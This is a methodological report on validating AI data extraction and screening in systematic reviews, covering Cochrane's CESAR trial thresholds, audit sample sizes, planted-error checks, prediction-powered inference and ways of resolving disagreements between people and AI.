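Flemyng (2025) surveyed 92 people with an interest in evidence synthesis and AI for *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*. Respondents supported using AI as long as no errors affected a review's findings or conclusions. The case for this standard is that doctors act on conclusions. A tool that gets 5% of items wrong may therefore be safer than one that gets 1% wrong, if the first tool's errors are all in trial start years and the second's are all in death counts.

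Human reviewers don't meet this standard either. When Xu and colleagues corrected the data in published meta-analyses of adverse events, 3.4% of those they could resolve gained or lost statistical significance. The standard is also hard to apply, because a team can't know whether an error changed the conclusion until someone finds the error.

A team could instead limit the risk that an error changes the review's conclusion. Suppose the main result depends on 40 data items, errors are independent, and the team will accept a 5% risk. If any error would change the conclusion, the error rate can be no higher than 0.13% per item, far below any human rate for data extraction discussed so far. If only one error in 20 would change it, the rate can be as high as 2.6%. The same tool could therefore be accurate enough for a review with a clear result but not for one with a borderline result.

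In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner points out that many people find AI acceptable if it leaves the findings unchanged, but that nobody has measured how often that happens. CESAR should supply the first figures, for both meta-analyses and ratings of how certain the evidence is.

### The rules in force

The position statement by Flemyng and colleagues is the closest thing to a common set of rules. It covers authors who publish with Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (mainly healthcare practice) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for the result, must keep human oversight, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. This includes AI used for screening and extraction, but generally not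 for correcting spelling.

The statement sets no accuracy threshold. It asks authors to consider who will use the review and for what, how much risk of error those readers can tolerate, and what could reduce that risk. This is vague, but applying the same percentage to an urgent outbreak review and a drug-licensing decision would be worse. According to the statement, authors can have more confidence in a tool if its developers tested it on material similar to that in their review.

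The details are in RAISE 3, the third paper in the responsible AI guidance that Thomas and Hair presented. Cochrane reproduces the paper's five grades of permitted use.

| Grade | What reviewers may do with the output |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, allowing for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Use it after a person has checked it, typically all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | Use it if the team has tested the tool in this review and found it adequate |
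| Exploratory and supplementary use | Take ideas from it, or use it in addition to the established process |
| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on it |

An AI agent gets the top grade for giving a reviewer an early sense of the literature, but not for the formal search. A protocol drafted by an LLM needs human verification. According to Thomas and Hair, any AI used for screening, data extraction or quality assessment needs validation within the review. Verification means checking whether particular outputs are right, while validation means testing whether the tool performs well enough on this kind of material. RAISE 3 gives "comparable to human performance" as an example of adequate performance, but doesn't specify whether that means the performance of one person or two.

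In *Right tool, right job*, an article from June 2026, Flemyng describes the rule for LLMs a little more loosely, saying that reviewers must either have people verify the outputs or validate the tool in their own review. She also lists reasons to reject a tool, such as performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies. By that test, the 96% accuracy that Elicit reported for its own product would not be enough to justify using it.

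### How CESAR decides when to drop a tool

CESAR is modelled on adaptive platform trials of drugs, in which investigators test several treatments against one shared control group and can add or drop treatments without starting again. With this design, five AI tools can be tested against one human comparison group instead of the five that separate studies would require.

In CESAR's control group, two trained researchers independently complete each step. The trial covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and put five others on a reserve list. The design has a weakness, because a tool added later may be tested on easier or harder reviews than the earlier tools were. A fair comparison would then use only the human results from the same reviews.

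Gartlehner, who leads the trial, discloses that RTI International, an institution he works with, owns equity in Nested Knowledge. He has no personal interest in either tool. Stopping rules set in advance leave less room for anyone to favour a product.

The trial sets two limits for each measure. The *futility boundary* is the minimum acceptable performance, and the investigators drop a tool that performs worse. The *non-inferiority margin* is the performance they are aiming for, and they also drop a tool if even the most optimistic end of its confidence interval falls short of it. The limits for data extraction changed between Gartlehner's slides and Flemyng's article in June. The slides are from a webinar on April 27, 2026, listed in the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026).

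| Measure | Limit | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Futility boundary | 90% | 92% |
| Sensitivity | Non-inferiority margin | 98% | 97% |
| Major errors | Futility boundary | 3% | 3% |
| Major errors | Non-inferiority margin | 2.5% | 2% |

The minimum sensitivity rose and the target sensitivity fell, while the target for major errors became stricter. Flemyng's article doesn't mention the earlier values or explain the change. The abstract of Gartlehner's protocol, published later in 2026, lists the measures but gives no thresholds, so this report uses the June values below.

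The screening limits stayed the same. Sensitivity must be at least 80%, with a target of 95%. For full-text screening, the tool must correctly reject at least 50% of ineligible articles (its specificity), with a target of 60%. It makes sense to require less specificity than sensitivity because people can still remove a wrongly included article later. CESAR also drops tools that users find too awkward, based on a standard usability questionnaire.

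The name "non-inferiority margin" is misleading. In an ordinary non-inferiority trial, a new treatment passes only if the pessimistic end of the confidence interval shows that it is not much worse than the control. CESAR's rule instead compares the optimistic end with a fixed number. Suppose a tool correctly extracts 94 of 100 items. The confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 87.5% to 97.2%, so it stays in the trial. If it extracts 940 of 1,000 correctly, the interval narrows to between 92.4% and 95.3%, and the investigators drop it. Staying in the trial therefore doesn't prove that a tool is good enough, and a tool tested on few items can stay in more easily than an equally accurate tool tested on many.

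The rule for major errors is also unclear. Flemyng's table applies the 2% margin to the upper end of the confidence interval, which for an error rate is the pessimistic end. Taken literally, this would make the 3% boundary irrelevant, because any tool with more than 3% major errors would already have failed the 2% test. The investigators probably mean the lower end, which fits their explanation that a tool should be dropped if even its most optimistic estimate falls short.

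The sensitivity limits came partly from Flemyng's 2025 survey. Gartlehner's April slides set the futility boundary at the 25th percentile of what respondents expected, which is lower than three quarters of them wanted. The non-inferiority margin was set at the 75th percentile, a level that would have satisfied three quarters of respondents. For extraction with AI, respondents typically expected 95% recall. The limits for major errors appear to come from the 2025 extraction trial.

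A survey is a reasonable starting point when nobody has agreed on a standard, but this one is weak evidence. It had only 92 respondents, and anyone with an interest could answer. Flemyng reports that some respondents were confused about what precision and recall meant in context, and that some expectations were higher than is currently feasible. The survey measured how accurate people want AI to be, which may have little to do with how accurate they are themselves.

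Cochrane planned interim analyses of CESAR for mid-2026 and results for later in the year. In September, Cochrane (2026) listed CESAR among its AI group's research but gave no results. The University for Continuing Education Krems gives the project's end date as November 30, but no interim or final results seem to be public as of early December.

### The human-only group would fail too

Gartlehner and colleagues' 2025 trial shows how demanding the June limits are. The table uses the optimistic end of each interval, as the investigators probably intend.

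| CESAR rule for extraction | AI plus human checker | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at least 92% | 89.4%, fails | 86.5%, fails |
| Optimistic estimate of sensitivity at least 97% | 90.1%, fails | 87.3%, fails |
| Major errors at most 3% | 2.5%, passes | 2.7%, passes |
| Optimistic estimate of major errors at most 2% | 2.2%, fails | 2.4%, fails |

Both groups fall far short of the sensitivity target. They would have passed the test for major errors in the bottom row under April's 2.5% margin, but they fail it under the margin set in June. Allowing for the clustering of errors would widen the intervals, which could let both groups pass that test. It would not change the result for the futility boundary for sensitivity, which doesn't depend on the interval.

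Different definitions may explain part of the shortfall, since the 2025 trial seems to have counted many wrong values as misses. Flemyng's article doesn't define sensitivity for extraction, and CESAR may count only omissions. If half of the misses in the 2025 trial were wrong values, counting only omissions would raise sensitivity to about 95% for the AI-assisted group and 93% for people alone. Both figures would then be above 92% but still below 97%. The mix of items also matters, because a description of the treatment can be "incomplete" in ways that a count of deaths cannot.

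Even allowing for this, reviewers probably expect more of AI than they achieve themselves. They typically wanted 95% recall from AI, but the human process many of them use every day reached 86.5% in the best direct test available. This is a reason to improve human practice as well as to question the 95% bar. One trial can't settle how much of each is needed, but CESAR could help a great deal by scoring its human control group against the same limits.

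Until then, it would be a mistake for review teams to use the fixed limits to decide whether to adopt an AI-assisted workflow. In the 2025 trial, rejecting the AI-assisted workflow for its sensitivity of 89.4% would have meant going back to a slower one with a sensitivity of 86.5%. The AI-assisted group would very likely have passed an ordinary non-inferiority test against the comparison group.

The limits make more sense for choosing which tools Cochrane should recommend to all its authors. Cochrane has other tools to choose from, so it loses little by dropping a fairly good one, and a recommended tool could repeat the same mistakes across hundreds of reviews. But even the strict limits allow many major errors. At the 2025 trial's average of 148 items per study, a 2% rate means about three major errors per study, or 30 in a review of ten trials. The people who told Flemyng that no error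 should affect the conclusions might not accept that.

### Adjusting the threshold to the harm and the checking

A single accuracy threshold for all data items will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. For the anxiety review, a team could reasonably accept errors in 1% of the main outcome data and 10% of the background details. An AI with 95% accuracy overall might meet both limits or fail the one for outcome data.

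The threshold for the AI's raw output also depends on how many of its errors people catch afterwards. If the AI gets a share *e* of items wrong and the checker corrects a share *c* of those errors without adding new ones, the final error rate is *e* × (1 − *c*). To do no worse than a human process with error rate *h*, the AI's own error rate can be at most *h* ÷ (1 − *c*). The table assumes that two people working together leave errors in 3% of items.

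| Share of the AI's errors that the checker corrects | Highest acceptable error rate for the AI |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One third | 4.5% |
| Half | 6% |
| Four fifths | 15% |

Cross-checking achieved roughly one third among the students in Tang and colleagues' experiment. A mediocre tool is therefore usable with a good checker, but a tool that works alone has to be much better. CESAR tests both arrangements, but Flemyng's table doesn't show whether the same limits apply to each.

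The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, so a team should apply it separately to the items that could change a conclusion. The team should also allow less error where the AI's mistakes tend to favour the treatment, because such mistakes don't cancel out when the results are pooled. The team can allow more error if the realistic alternative is one tired person or no review. During an outbreak, a review finished next week with errors in 5% of items may be more useful than one finished next year with errors in 3%.

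Checkers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the tool improves. Tahmasebi and colleagues imagine someone who asks a chatbot about an irregular mole and accepts its reassurance because its last ten answers on other subjects were good. Someone checking data extraction could become just as trusting after a long run of correct entries. Suppose a new version of a tool halves its error rate from 10% to 5%, but the checker now catches 20% of the errors instead of 60%. The finished table would have errors in 4% of items, the same as with the old version.

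## How many AI outputs should be checked, and which ones?

To rule out a major-error rate of 2%, a review team has to check at least 149 randomly chosen items and find no major errors. In practice the team needs to check more, because errors cluster in certain papers and checkers miss some errors. Sampling suits only less important items, so the team should check every number that goes into the main pooled result.

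The 2% is the limit that Cochrane's CESAR trial set in June 2026. The same calculations work for any other limit.

### The rule of three

An audit sample is a set of outputs, chosen by a stated rule, that someone checks to estimate the error rate of the rest. The best rule is to choose at random. Checkers who pick suspicious-looking items will find more errors, but the error rate among those items is a poor estimate of the rate among the others. A team can check both random and suspicious items if it keeps the two sets of results separate. Software can also screen every item for impossible values, such as a score of 60 on the 56-point anxiety scale.

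If a share *p* of all items is wrong, the chance that *n* random items are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2%, a sample of 100 items would contain no errors 13% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that the rate is lower. The usual convention is to rule out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound, which solves

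(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who reported no complications.

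If a sample of 30 items contains no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as 10%. With 300 items and no errors, it could be as high as 1%. For a 2% limit, the rule gives 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150 items, and the exact equation gives 149. Some researchers use a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance at each end and raises the number to 183. The destiny-evidence guide uses this kind of interval when it warns that a tool must get almost 40 out of 40 items right before the interval excludes 90% accuracy.

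The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the table. A table of 1,200 items needs a clean sample of 140, and a table of 100,000 needs 149. Checking a fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule. *Measuring Data Quality* (2023), a chapter of a guide to managing clinical-trial data, reports that many organisations check 10% of a trial's patients, or the square root of their number plus one. A clean 10% sample is compatible with an error rate of 10% in a review with 300 data items, but rules out anything above about 0.3% in a review with 9,000.

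The rule of three also leaves out what the team knew before the audit, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including. Suppose a team expects major errors in 2.5% of items, the rate in the AI-assisted group of Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, and gives that expectation the weight of 100 checked items. After 149 clean items, the upper bound on the major error rate would be about 2.2%. Evidence that a tool is very accurate would lower the bound instead, but DESTINY still lists the use of results from similar tasks as an open research question.

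### What happens when the checker finds an error

One major error doesn't prove that the rate is above 2%, but the team needs a larger sample to rule that out.

| Major errors found | Items needed to rule out 2% | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% |

The last column shows that a tool with an error rate one quarter of the limit still fails the smallest audit more than half the time. A team that expects a few errors should plan a larger sample and allow for them.

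A safe two-stage plan starts with 170 items and passes the tool if none has a major error. If exactly one does, the team checks 92 more and passes the tool if all of those are clean. A tool with a true major error rate of 2% would then pass just under 5% of the time. The team should not start with 149 items and extend the sample to 236 after finding an error, because the second chance to pass would let that tool through 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Standards bodies also publish plans that update the decision as results come in, such as BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*.

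In industry, this kind of audit is called acceptance sampling. A buyer inspects part of a delivery to decide whether to accept all of it. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) gives plans for one-off deliveries. With a 2% limit on defects, the buyer inspects 125 items from a delivery of 501 to 1,200 and allows no defects. For a delivery of 1,201 to 3,200, the buyer inspects 200 and allows one. These samples are smaller than those in the table because ISO accepts a risk of about 10% that a delivery at the limit will pass.

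ISO also calculates how good a supplier must be to pass reliably. In its example of packs of screws, the limit is a 3.15% defect rate, and the buyer inspects 125 packs, allowing one defect. The supplier will pass at least 95% of the time only if its defect rate is no higher than about 0.3%, or roughly a tenth of the limit.

Two of ISO's rules transfer well to reviews. Everyone involved must agree in advance what will happen to a delivery that fails, and the buyer can still refuse any faulty item found in a delivery that passes. A review team would likewise decide beforehand what will happen if the tool fails the audit, and would correct every error found even if it passes.

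The comparison has limits. Deciding whether a trial report's 24-week score was the right one to extract takes much more judgement than counting screws. A factory also makes many similar batches, so its buyers can adjust their inspections over time. Under a companion standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), buyers inspect more strictly when quality falls and less strictly when it stays high. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, stricter inspection starts when two batches fail in a run of five or fewer. Most reviews, however, have only one batch. A living review, which adds new trials as they appear, could use such a rule, but each update may contain too few trials for a meaningful audit.

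### Errors that share a paper

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, but one badly laid-out paper can cause several. Twenty items from one paper therefore contain less information about the overall error rate than 20 items from 20 papers. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of items checked per paper and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same paper. The formula is derived in the same way as the one for correlated errors in a pooled result. With 20 items per paper and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the clean sample grows from 149 items to about 430.

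| Items checked per paper | Design effect | Items needed | Papers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 180 | 60 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 210 | 42 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 285 | 29 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 430 | 22 |

Checking a few items from each of many papers requires the smallest sample, but it isn't always the least work, because checkers need more time to get familiar with a new paper than to check another item in one they already have open.

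The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but the study of ultrasound reports by Li, Deslandes and colleagues allows a rough estimate. The best model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.87 percentage points between reports. With 185 fields per report, independent errors would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.03, and the same calculation for the human assistant gives about 0.02. Major errors in trial reports could cluster more, because one wrong choice of outcome makes several items wrong. An audit that finds no errors can't be used to estimate the correlation. ISO recommends planning for clustering unless there is good evidence against it.

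### Errors that checkers miss

An audit may also find no errors because the checker missed them. If a checker catches a share *d* of errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *d*). When *d* is 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 149 rules out only rates above 2.5%, and the team needs 186 items with no errors found to rule out 2%. The team needs 299 when *d* is 50%, and about 450 when *d* is a third, as it was for Tang and colleagues' students.

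The team can measure *d* by planting known errors. Someone other than the checker alters 50 entries outside the audit sample, keeps a list of them, and mixes them with the items to be checked. If the checker finds 40 of the 50, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. A cautious team would use 66%, which raises the clean sample to about 225. Afterwards, the team restores all 50 entries, including those the checker missed.

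Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A checker will notice 140 patients in a group of 100 more easily than a mean from the wrong time point, so planting only absurd values would make the detection rate look too high. Checkers who know about the planted errors may also be more alert than usual, although in ordinary work the bigger worry is that they trust AI too much.

Evidence that planted errors work in data extraction is hard to find. The nearest precedent is in screening, where some methods hide known relevant records among the unread ones and count how many the screeners find. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, call the resulting estimates statistically sound but note that someone must first find the known records. Planting errors in an extraction table is easier because any correct entry can be altered.

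### Items too important to sample

An audit that rules out an error rate of 2% or more can still leave several errors. Suppose the anxiety review has 60 trials, and each supplies six numbers to the main meta-analysis: the mean, standard deviation and number of patients in each group. An error rate just under 2% would leave about seven of those 360 numbers wrong. One of the seven could be a standard error entered as a standard deviation, a mistake that can dominate the pooled result.

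Clinical-trial data managers already treat such items separately. *Measuring Data Quality* recommends checking 100% of the key safety and efficacy data. It reports commonly used limits of 0 to 10 errors per 10,000 fields for critical data, 20 to 100 for other data, and 50 overall. Confirming a limit of 10 per 10,000 (0.1%) from a sample would require checking about 3,000 items and finding no errors. Many reviews contain fewer items than that, so checking everything is the only practical option.

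The principle also applies to reviews, but the limits don't, because they are mostly for copying from completed forms. Taking data from medical records is closer to review work. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* reports between 104 and 257 errors per 10,000 fields, even though the study's staff were trained and their work was checked continuously. The lower rate divides the errors by all fields, and the higher rate divides them by only the fields that contained data.

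AI audits have the same problem. If half of a table's cells are trivial, such as trial numbers that software fills in automatically, including them halves the measured error rate. The sample should exclude those cells but include cells that the AI marked "not reported", because otherwise the audit would miss every omission.

### Lessons from deciding when to stop screening

Screening software often ranks records so that people read the most promising ones first. At some point the remaining records are probably all irrelevant, and the team has to decide whether to stop. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) proposed a statistical test for making this decision in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*.

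Suppose screeners have found 95 relevant records, 1,000 remain unread, and the team wants to find at least 95% of the relevant ones. It would miss that target if six or more of the unread records were relevant, since 95 ÷ 101 is 94%. The team reads the remaining records in random order. If six were relevant, the chance of finding none in the first 393 would be just under 5%, so the team can stop if the first 393 are all irrelevant.

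This method is safe but slow. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that it missed its target in 0.59% of test runs and saved an average of 17% of the work. Repke and colleagues tried 15 stopping methods on 81 sets of records, and this method was the only one that reliably met its target. Müller-Hansen also co-wrote that comparison, but the team published its code, so others can check the result.

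Simpler stopping rules can fail badly. In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) cite a test of stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row. In the worst 5% of runs, screeners would have found at most 53% of the relevant records. They say that a sound rule needs a target, a stated level of confidence and no settings that users must guess. Checking AI extractions until 20 in a row are right would meet none of these conditions. A tool that gets 5% of items wrong still has a 36% chance of getting the first 20 right.

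Teams should also publish their rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that, of 96 reviews and evidence maps that excluded records automatically, 57 did not report when they had stopped screening. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* recommends putting the acceptable error in the protocol and tracking its effect on the main meta-analysis. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) proposes stopping once the screened studies contain enough information for a decision. Teams auditing extraction could similarly check whether any missed errors could change the review's conclusion.

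A percentage limit on errors designed for extraction is dangerous in screening. If an AI rejects 5,000 abstracts and a person checks a random 149 and finds no mistakes, up to 100 of the rejected studies could still be relevant, which is more than many reviews include. The limit for screening has to apply to the share of relevant studies that the AI misses, as in Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test.

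### Using the checked sample to correct an average

Some projects need only an average across many articles, such as the share of trials with a high risk of bias. A random checked sample can then correct the AI's estimate without anyone checking the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method. For an average, it is

corrected estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(unchecked) − (1/*n*) Σ [*f*(checked) − *Y*]

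Here *f* is the AI's label and *Y* is the human label. The first term is the AI's average over the *N* unchecked articles. The second term subtracts the AI's average error on the *n* checked articles. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

Suppose an AI labels 30% of 2,000 unchecked trials as having a high risk of bias. People check another 200 trials, chosen at random. The AI labelled 62 of these as high risk, but 16 of those labels were wrong and it missed four high-risk trials, so the true number is 50. The AI therefore overestimates the share of high-risk trials by (62 − 50) ÷ 200, or six percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the unchecked trials is 30% − 6% = 24%.

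| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 30% | 28% to 32% |
| 200 human labels only | 25% | 19% to 31% |
| Both, with the correction | 24% | 19% to 29% |

The AI-only interval is narrow but wrong, because more AI labels can't remove a bias. The width of the corrected interval depends on

1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*) ÷ *n* + variance of *f* ÷ *N*)

which here is 1.96 × √(0.0964 ÷ 200 + 0.21 ÷ 2,000), or 4.7 percentage points. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 320 of them, so the AI saved people from reading 120 trials.

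If the AI is poor, its errors vary more than the human labels do, and the correction makes the interval wider. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the AI's labels by a weight, λ (lambda), in both terms. A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the AI is biased, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as human labels alone.

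The checked articles must be a random sample of the same kind of articles as the rest, and the team must not have used them to develop the AI's instructions. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a version of the method for cases where the same labels must also train the model. Any mistakes in the human labels carry over uncorrected into the result.

The method corrects the average but does not fix errors in individual labels. It therefore suits surveys of thousands of articles better than a meta-analysis of 60 trials, where people can check every important number.

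### An audit plan for 60 trials

Suppose an AI has extracted 40 items from each of the anxiety review's 60 trials, or 2,400 in all. The main meta-analysis uses six of the items from each trial. The team assumes that errors within the same paper have a correlation of 0.1 and that a checker catches 80% of major errors.

| Step | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Write down the limits, the sample and the consequences of failure before extraction starts | Established practice in industry; recommended for screening |
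| Main result | A person extracts all 360 numbers without seeing the AI's answers | Established practice for key trial data; limited evidence that independent work catches more errors |
| Other items | Check five random items per trial, 300 in all | Standard statistics; the correlation and detection rate are assumptions |
| Planted errors | Add 50. If the checker finds fewer than 40, a second person extracts the sampled items independently | Proposal, with a precedent in screening |
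| No major errors | Accept the remaining items | Standard statistics; the 2% limit is a choice |
| One major error | Check six more items per trial, 360 in all, and accept if these are clean | Standard statistics |
| Two or more, or any in the second sample | Check all 2,040 of the less important items | Proposal |
| New model, instructions or file-conversion software | Start a fresh audit | Proposal, with a precedent in industry |

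The first sample has a design effect of 1.4, so its 300 items are equivalent to about 214 independent ones. That is more than the 186 needed with an 80% detection rate, and the surplus allows for a second chance while keeping the overall chance of passing just under 5% for a tool with a true major-error rate of 2%. Taking items from all 60 trials adds little work, because someone has to open every paper for the main result anyway.

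If the tool passes at the first stage, people check 660 of the 2,400 items, plus the 50 planted errors. But only a very good tool is likely to pass. Ignoring clustering, a tool that makes major errors in 0.2% of items has about a 79% chance of passing, and one that makes them in 0.5% has about a 39% chance. A team that expects a major-error rate like the 2.5% in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial should skip the audit and check everything. For background details that can't affect the conclusions, a 5% limit would be reasonable, and two items per trial would then be enough for a clean audit.

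If the team improves the instructions and reruns the AI after a failed audit, it needs a new random sample for each further audit, and repeated attempts still weaken the test. A tool whose error rate stays at 2% has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three separate audits if it has a 5% chance of passing each one. Checking every output after the first failure avoids this problem. The errors found in the audit are still useful, because if the AI confused two time points in one trial, someone should look for the same mistake in the other 59.

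A team needs a new audit after a model update because the old sample came from a version it no longer uses. ISO likewise applies its inspection rules separately to each production process. Suppliers can help by announcing changes. Covidence says it continues to monitor its AI features after launch and updates their published performance records, but those records cover many reviews, and performance on the team's own review may differ.

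A model update partway through a review can leave too few trials to audit the new version by sampling. If the model changes after 40 of 60 trials, checking 15 items in each of the remaining 20 would give 300 items. With a design effect of 2.4, these would be equivalent to only 125 independent items, too few to rule out a 2% error rate. The team would do better to check those 20 trials in full, or to rerun all 60 with the new version and audit the results once.

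## What should happen when people and AI disagree?

If a person and an AI extract different values from a trial report, a third person should check both values against the report without knowing which came from the AI. This usually settles the conflict. Errors that the person and the AI share are more dangerous because nothing draws attention to them, so the third person should also check some of the matching answers.

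### How two people settle a disagreement

In its handbook, Cochrane tells reviewers to write a rule for resolving disagreements into the protocol. Usually, the reviewers discuss the disagreement first, and a third person decides if they still can't agree. If the disagreement stems from the trial report, the team asks the trial's investigators, and if that fails, it reports the disagreement in the review. Cochrane also recommends keeping a copy of each person's original answers. If the same item keeps causing disagreements, the instructions may need changing.

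Discussion works because each person can explain how they got their answer. Suppose Ana entered 14 for the drug group's mean anxiety score and Ben entered 13. Ben says he used the table of people who finished treatment. Ana points out that the protocol says to use everyone who joined, and they agree on 14 within a minute.

An AI can't take part in quite the same way. If Ana asks a model why it entered 13, it will write a new explanation based on the text, which may have little to do with how it produced the number. It may also drop a correct answer just because she questioned it. Ana may also treat the model's answer differently from Ben's, accepting it because the tool is usually right or dismissing it because it is only a machine.

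### When a person checks the AI's answers

AI extraction followed by human verification is the workflow with the best evidence. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, it was slightly more accurate than the human-only process and faster, although time was hard to track consistently.

This makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Little research has examined it among reviewers. In a discussion of data extraction with LLMs, Macnamara (2026) lists bias and complacency among the areas that may be worth investigating.

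In the closest test, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by an LLM.

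| What the checker saw | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| LLM explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from average accuracy and acceptance rates. People who read explanations were the fastest but missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy was only slightly lower (81%, against 86% with the full article) because they rarely rejected a right answer, so the problem would not show in an evaluation that reported only accuracy. If an AI got 10% of items wrong, checkers like these would leave errors in about 6% of items when they read explanations, 2.6% when they read the full article and 1.9% when they read the paragraphs.

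This was a harsh test of explanations because the researchers told the LLM to justify whatever answer it received, but told participants that a different AI would explain whether the answer was correct. Professional reviewers would probably be more careful than the participants. The paragraphs worked well for simple facts such as a study's location. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over the paragraph group could be due to chance.

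Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Warnings may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

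The effect is probably smaller for a count of deaths, which a checker can look up in the article, than for a risk-of-bias rating, which takes judgement, as reading a mammogram does. In the Gartlehner trial, it wasn't strong enough to make the AI-assisted results worse than the human-only ones.

Answers that people reach by checking an AI's suggestions are also a poor standard for judging that AI. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotes from community conversations by theme. Those who saw an LLM's suggestions tended to adopt them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. The LLM scored significantly higher when their labels were used as the reference standard. A review team that wants to know how accurate its AI is therefore needs answers from people who haven't seen the AI's answers.

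### When the person answers first

Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that an AI replace the second of the two human extractors, and that the second person instead reconcile differences between the AI's answers and the first person's. The first person works without seeing the AI's answers, which is good protection against fabrication. Seven of the AI answers in their test (4%) contained incorrect data, mostly invented values. A person reading the same article would hardly ever enter the same invented number, so nearly all such values would show up as conflicts. But the study only compared each tool with finished human data and didn't test the proposed workflow, so nobody knows how many errors would remain.

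In a variant, the AI checks a table that people have already completed. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, did this for 2,507 comparisons of scientific methods, explicitly to avoid automation bias. People extracted everything, GPT-4 looked for the supporting evidence in each paper, and a person settled any disagreement. The paper doesn't report how many errors this caught.

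Other projects suggest that checking human answers against AI output could catch many human errors, especially omissions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) had people label what texts reveal about their speakers, such as whether someone is vegetarian. The labels people gave were nearly always right, but for most categories they missed around half of the cases, some of which an LLM found. The texts were chosen partly because of disagreements, so these figures exaggerate how much people miss in general. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) used output from GPT-4.1 mini to recheck 100 human answers about how AI papers had created their data. It found that 26% of the answers were wrong, even though they had passed a human quality check. However, the automated ratings showed similar mistakes, so a person and an AI can misread the same paper in the same way.

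Independent extraction is the better of the two arrangements. An AI given the person's answer may just agree with it, and a separate AI extraction costs so little that there is no reason to take that risk. Neither arrangement saves as much time as AI extraction with a human checker, because a person still has to extract everything.

### When two models extract and a person settles the conflicts

In *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove most of the human work from data extraction. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both leading models in early 2024, independently extracted 23 items from each of 17 prostate cancer trial reports, 391 items in all.

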